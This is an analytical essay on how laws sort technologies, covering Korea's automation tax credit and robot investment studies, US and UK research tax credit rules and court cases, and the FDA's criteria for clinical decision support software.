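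An equipment test should give an early answer, but this case was not settled until ten years after the plant began operating. Most of the argument in the final judgment was about bookkeeping, though, and the tax office had refunded more than two thirds of the claim within six months. The court describes the credit's purpose as promoting investment, but KHNP had finished the reactor and run it for four years before claiming the credit, so it seems unlikely that the credit influenced the decision to build.

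### What happened to robots and jobs

Small firms kept their 7% credit, so economists could compare them with firms that lost part of theirs. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in a discussion paper, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. A full version, covering 2014 to 2021, is the first chapter of Braun's dissertation.

The International Federation of Robotics counts new robots by industry and country, but no such counts exist for individual firms, so Braun and co-authors begin with industries. After 2018, robot installations in Korea fell more in industries where a larger share of firms had lost part of the credit. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with 33 fewer new robots a year, about 4% of the average before the cut. After accounting for permanent differences between industries, installations ended up about 76% lower in the industries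 with the highest shares than in those with the lowest.

The chapter then compares Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, which also uses many robots and has a similar income per person. Korean robot installations fell by about 30% relative to Japanese ones. The chapter's introduction gives 28%, which ITIF repeats, but the coefficient in the results implies 30.2%. A second statistical method gives 547 fewer robots per industry per year, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

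These are very large responses to a small change in price. If the cut raised the after-credit cost of a robot by about 2%, a 30% fall means that each 1% increase in price reduced purchases by about 14%. Robots made in Korea sold for around $22,000 on average, so two percentage points of credit were worth about $440. Braun and co-authors consider their result broadly consistent with a study in which ending a 40% immediate write-off reduced investment by 17% to 20%. But by their figures, that write-off is worth about as much as the two points of credit, so the Korean response looks about 50% larger. That response also includes small firms, which the cut did not affect.

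The direction of the effect is probably right, but 30% seems too high for the credit alone. Firms may have seen the cut as a sign of worse to come from a government that was raising taxes on big business. The chapter mentions this explanation, which is plausible, but if it is right, a robot tax introduced by a friendlier government would not have the same effect. A slump in one or two industries could also look like an effect of the tax, because electronics and car makers buy a large share of all robots and the within-Korea comparison has only 31 industries. The chapter also describes the fall in Korean installations as starting in 2017, when the old rates still applied and a firm that expected the cut had good reason to buy early.

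For individual firms, the study uses company accounts. It matches about 2,500 affected and unaffected firms on industry, age, legal form, assets, staff costs and past investment, and compares how the two groups changed after 2018. The accounts do not show robots, so the study measures investment as the growth in all fixed assets, including buildings, ordinary machines and software, plus depreciation.

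The paper also splits the firms by how easily they can raise money, using an index based only on size and age. Larger and older firms count as financially unconstrained.

| Change at affected firms relative to unaffected ones | All firms | Constrained firms | Unconstrained firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of assets | Down 2.8 points | Down 5.5 points | No clear change |
| Number of employees | No clear change | No clear change | Up about 4% |
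| Staff costs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | No clear change | Up about 6% |

The fall in investment is also large, given that firms in the sample invested an average of 6% of their assets a year. The average effect on employment is 2%, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The discussion paper's abstract misleadingly says that affected firms increased employment. ITIF misstates the rates but reports the employment result correctly.

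Braun and co-authors read the 4% as evidence that robots and workers are substitutes. They suggest that unconstrained firms bought fewer robots, spent the money on other equipment and hired people to do the work. This may be true, but nobody observed it. The firms that hired were not the ones that cut investment, and these accounts would not show a shift from robots to other machines if total investment stayed the same. The contrast between the two groups is also weak, because the gap between the estimates, 4.3% for unconstrained firms and 1.9% for constrained ones, is smaller than its standard error.

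At about the same time, the government also cut the credit for safety equipment by two percentage points, reduced research credits for large firms and raised several other taxes. It raised the minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018, which probably hurt small firms most, because they tend to pay less. If small firms hired fewer people as a result, the firms affected by the automation change would seem to have added staff by comparison. Matching firms on staff costs reduces this problem but may not remove it.

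A new limit on working hours is perhaps a more serious rival explanation. From July 2018, the maximum working week fell from 68 hours to 52, starting with employers of 300 or more people. A large firm that needed more people to cover the same hours would have more employees and little change in its wage bill, which is the pattern the study found among larger and older firms. The study's explanation is that the new staff were mostly low-paid.

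The study's claim that the old credit had caused wasteful investment has weaker support. Sales and profits rose at unconstrained firms after the cut, and the study concludes that these firms had been buying too many robots. To connect the improvement to investment, it first estimates how much the cut changed each firm's investment, and then how that predicted change relates to sales and profits. The first step fails for the unconstrained firms. The F statistic, which measures how well the cut predicts investment, is 0.19, far below the common rule of thumb of at least 10. One of the resulting estimates implies that investing an extra 1% of assets would eliminate more than 99% of a firm's profit in the same year. The study acknowledges the problem and uses a significance test that remains valid despite it, but the test does not make the size of the estimates meaningful.

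The labour economists Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same cut and, according to Braun, also found fewer robots and some movement toward labour. Among firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8% while earnings per worker fell. They rely mostly on the revenue limits for small firms, whereas in Braun's sample, business group membership often determines whether a firm lost the credit. Comparing firms on either side of a revenue limit should make it easier to separate the effect of the cut from that of a change like the minimum wage, which would not be expected to stop at the same limit. Both methods give a figure of about 4%, which is somewhat reassuring, although in both studies it comes from a subgroup of firms.

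By contrast, Braun cites research on a Finnish subsidy for new technology, which found that firms used the equipment to make new kinds of products and did not replace workers in their existing production.

None of this research tests the Korean list as a classification. The government changed the rate but not the list, so the studies measure the effect of making all the listed equipment more expensive at once. If the equipment as a whole replaced workers, a legislature would still not know whether the robot controllers or the order-management software was responsible. The distinction could matter a good deal, since Asia Business Daily reported opposite employment results for robots and AI.

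### From automated machines to favoured technologies

The old credit no longer exists. In the Ministry of Economy and Finance's (2024) version of the Act, Article 24 contains an "Integrated Investment Tax Credit", and five articles next to it were deleted in December 2018 and December 2020. *Does tax simplification enhance utilization and equity?* dates the merger of Korea's scattered investment credits to 2018, which would make it another change in the same year as the cut. A separate article of the Act now rewards firms for hiring.

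The new credit depends on which technology an investment serves. In February 2026 The Asia Business Daily reported rates of 1% to 10% for general investment, 3% to 12% for "new growth" technologies and 15% to 30% for national strategic technologies such as semiconductors and batteries. An ordinary factory robot presumably gets the general rate, so its buyer gains little from calling it automated. To get a higher rate, a facility must now be listed under one of the other two categories.

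Those lists are long, and one of them describes both assistive and autonomous machines. In a 2025 draft of the Act's enforcement rule, the Ministry of Economy and Finance's *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2025), the new growth list includes factories that make:

- teaching robots that assist schoolteachers
- care robots that help nurses with simple, repetitive work
- wearable robots that strengthen the person who wears them
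- robots that plan their own route and work autonomously in farming, construction, logistics or security

All four fall into the same class. South Korean officials can evidently express in legal language the difference between assisting a person and working alone, but they did not make the credit depend on it. If anything, the entry for mobile robots favours autonomy, because it excludes robots that follow a fixed path.

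In 2025 the finance ministry commissioned a study of tax support for AI, SeoulTech's *인공지능 연구개발, 투자 촉진을 위한 합리적 지원 방안 검토*. It found that the existing rules confined AI to five groups of technology, such as language understanding and visual understanding. Generative AI and AI agents were not among them, and firms could not be sure whether they qualified. A list of specific technologies can thus become outdated because it misses new products, the opposite of the problem with the broad microprocessor clause, which takes in more and more of them.

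The government's answer was to write new entries. Shin & Kim's *2025년 세제개편안 I* (2025), a law firm's note on the tax proposals of July 2025, lists the AI technologies that would become national strategic ones:

- generative AI
- AI agents
- improved learning and inference
- low-power computing for AI
- "human-centred" AI

The last of these is in the same favoured class as AI agents, although it sounds like a preference for augmentation. An insurer's supplier could therefore qualify with either a system that settles claims on its own or one that advises a clerk.

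The proposals also made data centres eligible, but under a test based on purpose. The Ministry of Economy and Finance draft covers servers, storage, power supply and cooling if their main purpose is to provide AI services that use the listed technologies. It applies to investment from 1 January 2025, several months before the ministry wrote it. An invoice can show that a firm bought processors, but not whether it will use them mainly for AI services or for other work such as weather forecasts and film effects. At the lowest rates in each range, a $100,000 server that meets the test earns a $15,000 tax credit as a strategic investment, compared with $1,000 as a general investment.

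Kim (2026), in *1 GW Costs 70 Trillion Won, but Not a Single Company Benefits*, reports industry complaints that the credit excludes leased and ancillary facilities and gives cloud services only 1%. The finance ministry defends restrictions on rented facilities, while the science ministry holds that a facility is an AI data centre whether its owner or a tenant uses it. The ministries disagree about leasing rather than about what AI is, but a company that plans to rent out its servers still cannot tell from the equipment which rate it will get.

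Officials keep extending the lists. According to the same Asia Business Daily report, the number of listed strategic facilities would rise from 61 to 64, and the number of new growth facilities from 187 to 193. The Ministry of Finance and Economy's March 2026 draft, *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026), adds cleaner ships and a special electrical steel. It also changes how firms count a facility's hours of use, so that temporary use for a favoured technology counts too. An auditor applying that rule needs the firm's operating records as well as its invoices.

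In August 2026 the government proposed another tax credit, for goods that firms produce in South Korea. Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026) lists the six fields it would cover, including parts for AI robots.

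## Qualifying activity judged afterwards in research tax credits

A research tax credit depends on how people did the work, whereas South Korea's equipment list classified machines by their descriptions. Inspectors often have to judge this years after the work ended. The United States introduced its credit in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). About 105,000 taxpayers claimed it in 2021, and Accounting Today calls it the largest domestic issue in the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) examinations of large businesses.

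The research tax credit does not depend on whether a technology helps workers or replaces them. But a credit for augmenting AI would also require tax officials to sort firms by what they do with technology, and officials have more than forty years' experience of trying to do that for research.

### Four tests and an 80% rule

Under the general rule in the U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, usually known as section 41, the credit is 20% of the amount by which a firm's research expenses exceed a base amount. The details are in a Treasury regulation, which appears in the government's online code as eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*. Work must pass four tests:

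- Its costs must be of a kind that section 174, another part of the tax code, treats as research expenses. In practice, the firm must have been uncertain how to make or design something.
- The firm must be trying to discover technological information, using engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences.
- It must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, a process or a piece of software.
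- Substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Experimentation here means identifying an uncertainty and one or more ways to resolve it, then evaluating them, for example through simulation or systematic trial and error. Work that passes all four tests still does not qualify for the credit if it falls under one of eight exclusions, such as research abroad, research in the social sciences, and research that someone else funds.

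Two of the regulation's examples involve companies that need software to spread incoming requests across their web servers. One picks a standard method without testing any alternative, and its work doesn't qualify. The other designs and tests several new methods because existing ones fail under its highly volatile demand, and its work qualifies. An inspector who saw only the finished programs might not be able to tell which company's work had qualified for the credit.

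"Substantially all" means at least 80% of the research activities, measured by cost or on another reasonable and consistent basis. Suppose a software company spends $1 million developing a claims system to sell to insurers.

| | Cost of the work | Cost of experimentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | $1,000,000 | $780,000 | 78% |
| Model that drafts decisions | $600,000 | $540,000 | 90% |
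| Screens, data transfer and other parts | $400,000 | $240,000 | 60% |

The system as a whole fails by two percentage points. The company can then apply the "shrinking-back rule", which repeats the tests on the most significant part of the component, and if necessary on smaller and smaller parts. The drafting model passes with 90%. All $600,000 spent on it can count, including the $60,000 of routine work, as long as that work meets the section 174 test and no exclusion applies. But the claim leaves out $240,000 of experimentation on the other parts. If the company had shifted $20,000 from routine work to experiments, the whole $1 million could have qualified.

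The regulation illustrates the rule with a motorcycle engine that fails the tests for the credit and a new carburetor that may pass them. In a software example, a manufacturer installs a standard business system, mostly by choosing among the supplier's templates. The project as a whole does not qualify, but the manufacturer's work designing and testing new software to keep the old and new systems synchronised does.

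Shrinking back makes the 80% threshold less harsh, but it requires more detailed records. A company that knows only what the whole system cost cannot prove that the drafting model met the threshold.

### Software for the back office

The treatment of internal-use software is the closest parallel to a line between kinds of AI. In 1986 Congress excluded software that a firm develops primarily for its own use, but let the Treasury make exceptions by regulation. Settling those exceptions took thirty years.

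In 1998 the Tax Court ruled on credits that the bank holding company Norwest had claimed for 67 internal software projects. The court examined a sample of eight and allowed only one, an ambitious new system for organising the bank's business around its customers. It found that the other seven did not involve enough innovation or technical risk. The court also held that "discovering information" meant going beyond what was already known in the field.

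The Treasury adopted a similar discovery test in January 2001 but proposed to eliminate it later that year, as Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001) describes. The current regulation expressly does not require a firm to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals. This is a clear case of boundary drift, because the statute's words about discovering information did not change.

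Firms were then unsure which rules applied to internal software. The Treasury let them use its January 2001 rules, but only if they accepted the discovery test as well. FedEx wanted to combine the January rules on internal software with the later, easier standard for discovery. A federal court in Tennessee allowed this in 2009 because the Treasury had already replaced the discovery test.

Under the final rules (IRS, 2016), software is internal only if the firm develops it for "general and administrative functions", meaning financial management, human resources and support services. Software is not internal if the firm sells it, or if it lets outsiders start transactions or look up data on the firm's system. Commentators objected that the definition went beyond the back office by including inventory management, marketing and legal services. According to Mondaq, the IRS kept the definition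 because it considered the benefits to outsiders incidental.

Internal software can still earn the credit if it passes a "high threshold of innovation" test as well as the usual ones:

- It must be innovative, meaning that it would cut costs, raise speed or bring some other measurable improvement that is substantial and economically significant.
- The firm must commit substantial resources, with substantial uncertainty, for technical reasons, about whether it will recover them within a reasonable period.
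- The firm must be unable to buy software that would do the job without changes that would themselves be innovative and risky.

The definition of "innovative" could easily reward replacing human work with software. In one of the regulation's examples, a company replaces several personnel databases with a single system so that staff enter each employee's details only once, and the time saved helps the project qualify. Under a credit for augmenting AI, the same saving might be a warning sign.

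Classification also depends on the firm's business, so an official would need to understand the company as well as the program. If a manufacturer pays its employees' health claims itself and writes software to manage the reserves, the regulation treats the software as internal, because valuing reserves is financial management. An insurer could argue that similar software is part of its main business and not administrative.

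Much modern software serves both employees and outsiders. The regulation presumes that such "dual-function" software is internal, but a firm can separate out any part that only outsiders use. If outsiders will probably account for at least 10% of the use of the remainder, the firm may count a quarter of the remainder's cost toward the credit. The regulation illustrates these rules with several versions of a $50,000 project that meets the ordinary research tests.

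| What the firm can show | Amount it can count |
|---|---|
| Half the cost is for a part that only outsiders use | $25,000 |
| Half the cost is for such a part, and outsiders account for 15% of the use of the rest | $31,250 |
| No separate part, but outsiders account for 15% of the use | $12,500 |
| No separate part, and outsiders account for 5% of the use | Nothing, unless the software passes the innovation test |

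A legislature could write a similar rule for AI that partly helps workers and partly replaces them, but it would have to decide how to measure use. The regulation accepts processing time, the amount of data transferred or the number of screens, provided that the method is objective and reasonable for the industry. The results could differ widely, since customers might see half the screens of a claims portal but account for only 5% of its processing time.

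The firm makes this estimate when development begins, and its intent at that point decides the classification. If the firm later improves internal software to sell it, the improvements are classified separately and the original stays internal. This gives firms certainty, but it also means actual use doesn't change the classification.

### What courts accept as proof

Firms claiming the research credit may keep records in any form, as long as the records are detailed enough to substantiate the claim. Courts have had to decide how much detail is enough, and they have not been entirely consistent.

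In 2014 the Tax Court accepted 11 of 12 sample projects from Eric Suder's company, which designed telephone systems for small and medium-sized businesses. The company lacked precise records of everyone's research hours, but the court found the estimates credible because they came from managers who knew the work. The court reduced the portion of Suder's own very high pay that could count. Five years later, the flour producer Siemer Milling lost its whole claim. The company had worked on new products and processes, but its records did not show what alternatives it had evaluated or how it had tested them.

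The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* lost in 2023 even though much of its work was new. It had claimed credits for 11 first-in-class vessels and argued, in effect, that new vessels must be the product of experimentation. According to Boast, a company that sells help with research claims, the Tax Court replied that the 80% test applies to activities, not to a product's physical parts. The appeals court disagreed with some of the Tax Court's reasoning but upheld the result. It wrote, in a passage quoted by Baker Tilly, that the "Taxpayer claimed more tax credit than it could prove."

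Senior staff's time is particularly hard to classify. In *Scott Moore v. CIR* (Seventh Circuit, 2024), the owner of Nevco, a scoreboard manufacturer, and her husband had claimed the company president's salary and bonus as research costs. They lost because they could not show how much time he had spent doing research or directly supervising it.

The most informative recent decision is *George v. Commissioner*, which the Tax Court issued in February 2026. A large poultry producer had claimed credits for trials of feed additives, vaccines and genetic lines after hiring consultants to study which of its past activities might qualify. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First*, the judge opened by asking "which came first, the research or the research credit study?" The court accepted the trials that had good records and rejected others that did not. Bloomberg Tax's *Tax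 Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026) puts the accepted expenses at about $14.3 million over three years.

The company had limited its claim to supplies because its employees' wages were hard to divide between research and ordinary work, according to Weaver's *Don't Let Your Research Tax Credits Fly the Coop*. It also lacked adequate records of its research spending in earlier years, which it needed to show an increase. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Awards Limited Research Tax Credits* (2026) reports that the court therefore limited the credit to 6% of the accepted expenses. That comes to roughly $860,000, compared with the more than $4.4 million the company had claimed. The company avoided penalties because it had reasonably relied on its consultants.

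The court in *George* also accepted that a firm can pass the 80% test without precise time logs, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale*. Grant Thornton contrasts this with the more mathematical approach in *Little Sandy Coal*. A firm with good test results but rough estimates of hours might do better under *George* than under *Little Sandy Coal*, even though the 80% threshold is the same.

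Courts also have to separate the cost of research from the cost of ordinary business. Union Carbide tested improvements to its processes during normal production runs and claimed the raw materials it had used. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the company would have bought those materials even without the research. In *George*, the full cost of raising the test chickens could count because they were a "pilot model" of a new product (KPMG, 2026). A company that tests a new process on ordinary goods may therefore be able to claim much less than one that tests the goods themselves.

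Another recent decision, *Smith v. Commissioner*, concerned an architectural partnership that had claimed credits for design work its clients paid for. The Tax Court ruled in June 2026 that the partnership could claim credits only for research expenses that exceeded those payments, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court revisits funded research rules in design credit dispute*. Miller & Chevalier explains that a designer must keep substantial rights in the research to claim credits, and that payments don't count as funding if they depend on its success. Two architects could therefore do the same experiments and receive different credits because their contracts differ.

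### An AI system before a UK tribunal

The UK also gives tax relief for research and development (R&D). Its guidelines require a project to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. In 2024 a tribunal applied this definition to AI.

The company, Get Onbord, had built a system to automate "know your client" checks, which verify a customer's identity and assess the risk of money laundering. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, called the work "impressive" but refused the claim because it did not think the project advanced overall knowledge or capability. HMRC's officer had no experience in technology, according to Taxation's *Application satisfied tests for research and development* (2024). The project also relied heavily on open-source code, so the tribunal had to consider whether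 the company had done more than assemble existing tools.

ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024) reports that Get Onbord won. MHA's *Landmark tribunal ruling* (2024) highlights the burden of proof. The company had to make its case first, but once it had given credible technical evidence, HMRC had to answer with its own evidence. This seems fair, since otherwise an official could defeat any claim by remaining unconvinced. But Haslehurst warns in *Get Onbord Ltd* that the decision doesn't bind other tribunals. In May 2026 the First-tier Tribunal, which had also decided Get Onbord's case, dismissed an appeal about the same guidelines in *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026).

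One aim of Get Onbord's project was to achieve better results than human analysis, according to *HMRC loses landmark R&D tax tribunal case*, by the consultancy ABGI UK. This didn't count against the company, because research relief is available for both assistive and autonomous systems. If Parliament had reserved the relief for AI that augments workers, the tribunal would have had to consider what would happen to the people who had been doing the checks, and the company's technical evidence would not have shown that.

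HMRC still does not expect its caseworkers to be technical experts. In HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), officials explained that caseworkers test a claimant's evidence against the law and the guidelines. The officials rejected early review by sector specialists as a disproportionate use of resources. One participant said the wait for HMRC's own IT specialists was three to four months.

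### Error rates and new forms

HMRC first estimated that £338 million of R&D relief for 2020–21 went to claims that broke the rules. It then examined a random sample of small firms' claims and raised the estimate to £1.13 billion, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). A tax authority that checks only claims that look suspicious can badly underestimate how often ineligible claims succeed.

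| Year | Share of relief lost to error and fraud | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1,127 million |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1,337 million |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 (illustrative) | 5.3% | £442 million |
| 2025–26 (illustrative) | 5.3% | £475 million |

The first two rows come from HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), the third from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the rest from HMRC's 2025–26 accounts. The 2023–24 figure is uncertain, with a range of 3.8% to 11.1%.

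In the 2021–22 sample of small and medium-sized firms, 49% of claims were correct. In another 21%, the firm had done some research but asked for too much relief, and in 30% it had done no qualifying research. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, so most of the errors came from misunderstanding, carelessness or bad advice. Firms can also relabel ordinary spending as research, as companies in China did to get a lower tax rate.

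The worst results were in sectors where research is rare. Only 16% of claims from hotels and caterers were correct, compared with 52% in manufacturing. In an example from HMRC, an agent persuades a small restaurant to claim for developing recipes and takes £1,600 of the £4,000 relief. A year later, the restaurant has to repay all £4,000 with interest. US farmers have received similar promises, and the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Research Credits on the Farm* advises them to be wary of large credits for research they didn't know they were doing.

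These rates measure disagreement with HMRC's view, which is not always right. If Get Onbord had accepted the refusal, its claim would have looked like an error. But HMRC's mistakes probably don't explain most of the 30%, since most restaurants seem unlikely to resolve any technological uncertainty.

Since August 2023, each UK claim has needed an additional information form, which gives HMRC details of the projects and costs. Before then, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. Claims fell from 90,000 in 2022–23 to 61,000 in 2023–24. HMRC's analysis of an earlier drop found the largest reductions among claims for less than £20,000 of spending and in sectors such as hospitality and the arts. That pattern is consistent with stricter rules deterring bad claims.

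It is much harder to attribute the fall in errors to the form itself. HMRC's sample for 2021–22 consisted of claims it received in that year. If it sampled the next year in the same way, the biggest fall in the error rate, from 17.6% to 9.9%, came before the form was compulsory. HMRC had also increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and the government had made the relief for small firms less generous, which would discourage small claims of every kind.

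HMRC partly attributes the lower illustrative rates for the last two years to the form. But those rates are projections, and the projected error rate for the small-firm scheme is 11.0%, almost the same as the 11.1% measured for 2023–24. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps the larger share of relief that now goes through schemes with lower error rates. The auditor qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in R&D relief, according to the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog.

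The United States is adding a similar duty to Form 6765, which firms use to claim the research credit. Most larger claimants will have to list the main business components that make up 80% of their research expenses, up to 50 components. For each one, they must describe the information they were trying to discover, and for software they must state whether it is internal, dual-function or neither. This becomes compulsory for tax years that begin in 2026, so it is too early to know whether it reduces errors.

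### Adapting the method to augmenting AI

A credit for augmenting AI could reasonably insist, as research credits do, on records made at the time of the work. An insurer might have to document which tasks its clerks did before it installed a claims system, and which they kept afterwards. The poultry producer's missing records are a warning, because nobody can measure a change without knowing the starting point. The UK also plans a pilot in May 2026 that would let most small and medium-sized firms ask HMRC whether a project meets the definition of R&D before they claim.

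Putting the burden of proof on the claimant makes sense for research, because the firm ran the experiments and can keep the results. It works less well for jobs, because the insurer has no record of how many clerks it would have employed without the system.

Splitting a system into components could be misleading too. Suppose the insurer buys a tool that flags points a clerk might miss, together with software that drafts decisions and replaces four of the five clerks. A shrinking-back rule might let the insurer claim the credit for the flagging tool. Experiments on a carburetor are still experiments if the rest of the engine is ordinary, but the flagging tool cannot augment the work of the four clerks the drafting software replaced.

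The biggest difference is that research has at least begun when a firm claims the credit, and can qualify even if it fails, whereas substitution may come after the claim. The insurer could keep all five clerks during the year of its claim and dismiss four of them two years later. A test based on its intent at the start, like the one for internal-use software, would let it keep the credit if its original plan was honest. A repayment rule could cover the later dismissals, but proving their cause would be just as hard.

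## Medical software that a clinician can check

A maker of medical software needs to know before selling it whether US law treats it as a medical device. A device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while hospitals can buy other software without any FDA review. Since 2016, the answer has depended partly on whether a doctor can check the software's advice, so US device law contains an unusually detailed test of whether a system is assistive.

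### How software becomes a device

The US definition of a medical device depends on intended purpose, which American lawyers call intended use. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that it covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, treating or preventing disease. Identical code can therefore be a device in one product and not in another. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on software that advises clinicians, gives the example of software that analyses retinal images to decide who may enter a building, which is not a device. The same analysis would be a device if the maker sold it for finding eye disease.

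A maker can't always avoid FDA oversight by wording its claims carefully. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a product's functionality can trigger oversight as well as its labelling and claims. The agency applied this principle broadly in a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure. It argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so calling the product a wellness tool made no difference. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider this argument weak.

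In January 2026 the FDA largely abandoned it. Wearables may now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if, among other conditions, they make no disease claims and do not guide treatment. The WHOOP letter concerned a consumer product. Warning letters about software that advises clinicians are hard to find, so developers of that software have to work out the rules mainly from the FDA's guidance.

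### Four criteria for leaving software unregulated

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the definition of a device. Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition if it meets all four criteria below. The short names for the criteria are not in the statute.

| Criterion | What the maker must intend | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor | Software that highlights a suspicious spot on a scan |
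| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline | Software that works on raw sensor data |
| 3. Support | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Software that advises patients directly |
| 4. Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software | A list of treatments with no account of how the software chose them |

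All four criteria concern what the maker intends. The law requires the maker to give clinicians an opportunity to review the advice, but the maker doesn't have to show that they do. Software does not become a device just because the clinicians at one hospital accept every suggestion within seconds.

The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both an unregulated guideline search and a regulated image analyser. After public comment, the health secretary can bring an excluded function back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

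The inputs criterion keeps many assistive systems under regulation and does not separate software that helps from software that decides. A radiologist who uses software to highlight spots on a scan still reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, but the software is regulated as a device. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can escape regulation, even if it has more influence on what happens to the patient. Regulators had long treated software that analyzes images and signals as a device, and the criterion preserves that practice.

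The least obvious word in the inputs criterion is "pattern", which the FDA applies to repeated measurements. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and its examples only partly settle where a pattern begins.

| Counts as a pattern | Does not count as a pattern |
|---|---|
| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor | One glucose result from a laboratory |
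| Hourly pulse and oxygen readings | A hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Average number of steps a day |
| A sequencer's file of a patient's genetic variants | The result of an authorised test for a lung cancer mutation |

The January 2026 guidance added that routine vital signs from separate appointments do not normally count as a pattern. Gonzalez and Newberger regard this as more a clarification than a change. In the table's last row, two programs could recommend the same lung cancer drug because of the same mutation, but the one that reads the sequencer's file is a device, while the one that reads the test result need not be.

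### How the FDA's reading changed

The criteria have not changed since 2016, but the FDA has interpreted them in four different ways. Its first draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), set strict requirements for independent review. It required that the clinician be able to "reach the same recommendation on his or her own" and that the supporting sources be publicly available. But it allowed unregulated software to give specific advice. Its examples included programs that suggest platinum-based chemotherapy for patients with a BRCA mutation, or raising the oxygen by a stated amount for patients with acute respiratory distress.

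In a second draft in 2019, the FDA borrowed an international framework that grades software by how much its information matters to a decision. According to Hogan Lovells (2019), the FDA would count software as decision support only if it "informs" the management of a patient. Software that "drives" management, or that treats or diagnoses, would not qualify. Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* describes the agency's plan to focus on software for serious or critical conditions.

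In its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA read the support criterion narrowly instead of using this framework to interpret the criteria. Software could offer a list of diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, but it did not meet the criterion if it gave one specific answer or a risk score. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information.

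The law firm Covington suggests that the FDA also treated the plural "recommendations" in the statute as significant. Developers therefore seemed to need to offer several options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Software that gives only a single recommendation still fails the support criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency now uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce device law against the product.

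| Software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatment options for a clinician | Not a device | Not a device |
| Points to one approved chemotherapy drug | Device | Not a device, if the patient fits the drug's approved label |
| Recommends one antibiotic for a clinician to consider | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from routine results | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
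| Identifies patients who may have opioid addiction | Device | No longer among the examples |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |

The chemotherapy software has moved across the legal line twice, counting the 2017 draft, which never took effect. This is a pure case of boundary drift because neither the statute nor the software had to change.

Lawyers disagree about what the 2026 revision did. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* concludes that software with a single recommendation can now be "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger argue that such software is still a device, but one the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The text mostly supports Gonzalez and Newberger, although the chemotherapy example supports Cooley. The difference matters to developers because, if the software is still a device, the FDA can start regulating it without showing that it had misread the statute.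 A hospital that buys the antibiotic software today is buying a medical device that the FDA has not reviewed.

Covington points out that the FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate". Two specialists may disagree about whether a patient has only one reasonable treatment, and the developer has to predict the answer for patients it has never seen.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the support criterion. Critics objected, correctly, that the statute contains no such limit. The 2026 guidance instead considers urgency under independent review, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. This fits the statute better, since the statute does require that the clinician can review the recommendation.

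The move changed little in practice. A sepsis alarm counted as a device before and still does. The move is also incomplete, because the FDA now says in its examples that urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4". Neither version defines how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to independent review, and deleted the passage that described single answers as a particular danger. It still warns that clinicians may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this concern with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, before smartphones were common. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the article's age is a weak reason to doubt automation bias, which researchers have tested in many experiments.

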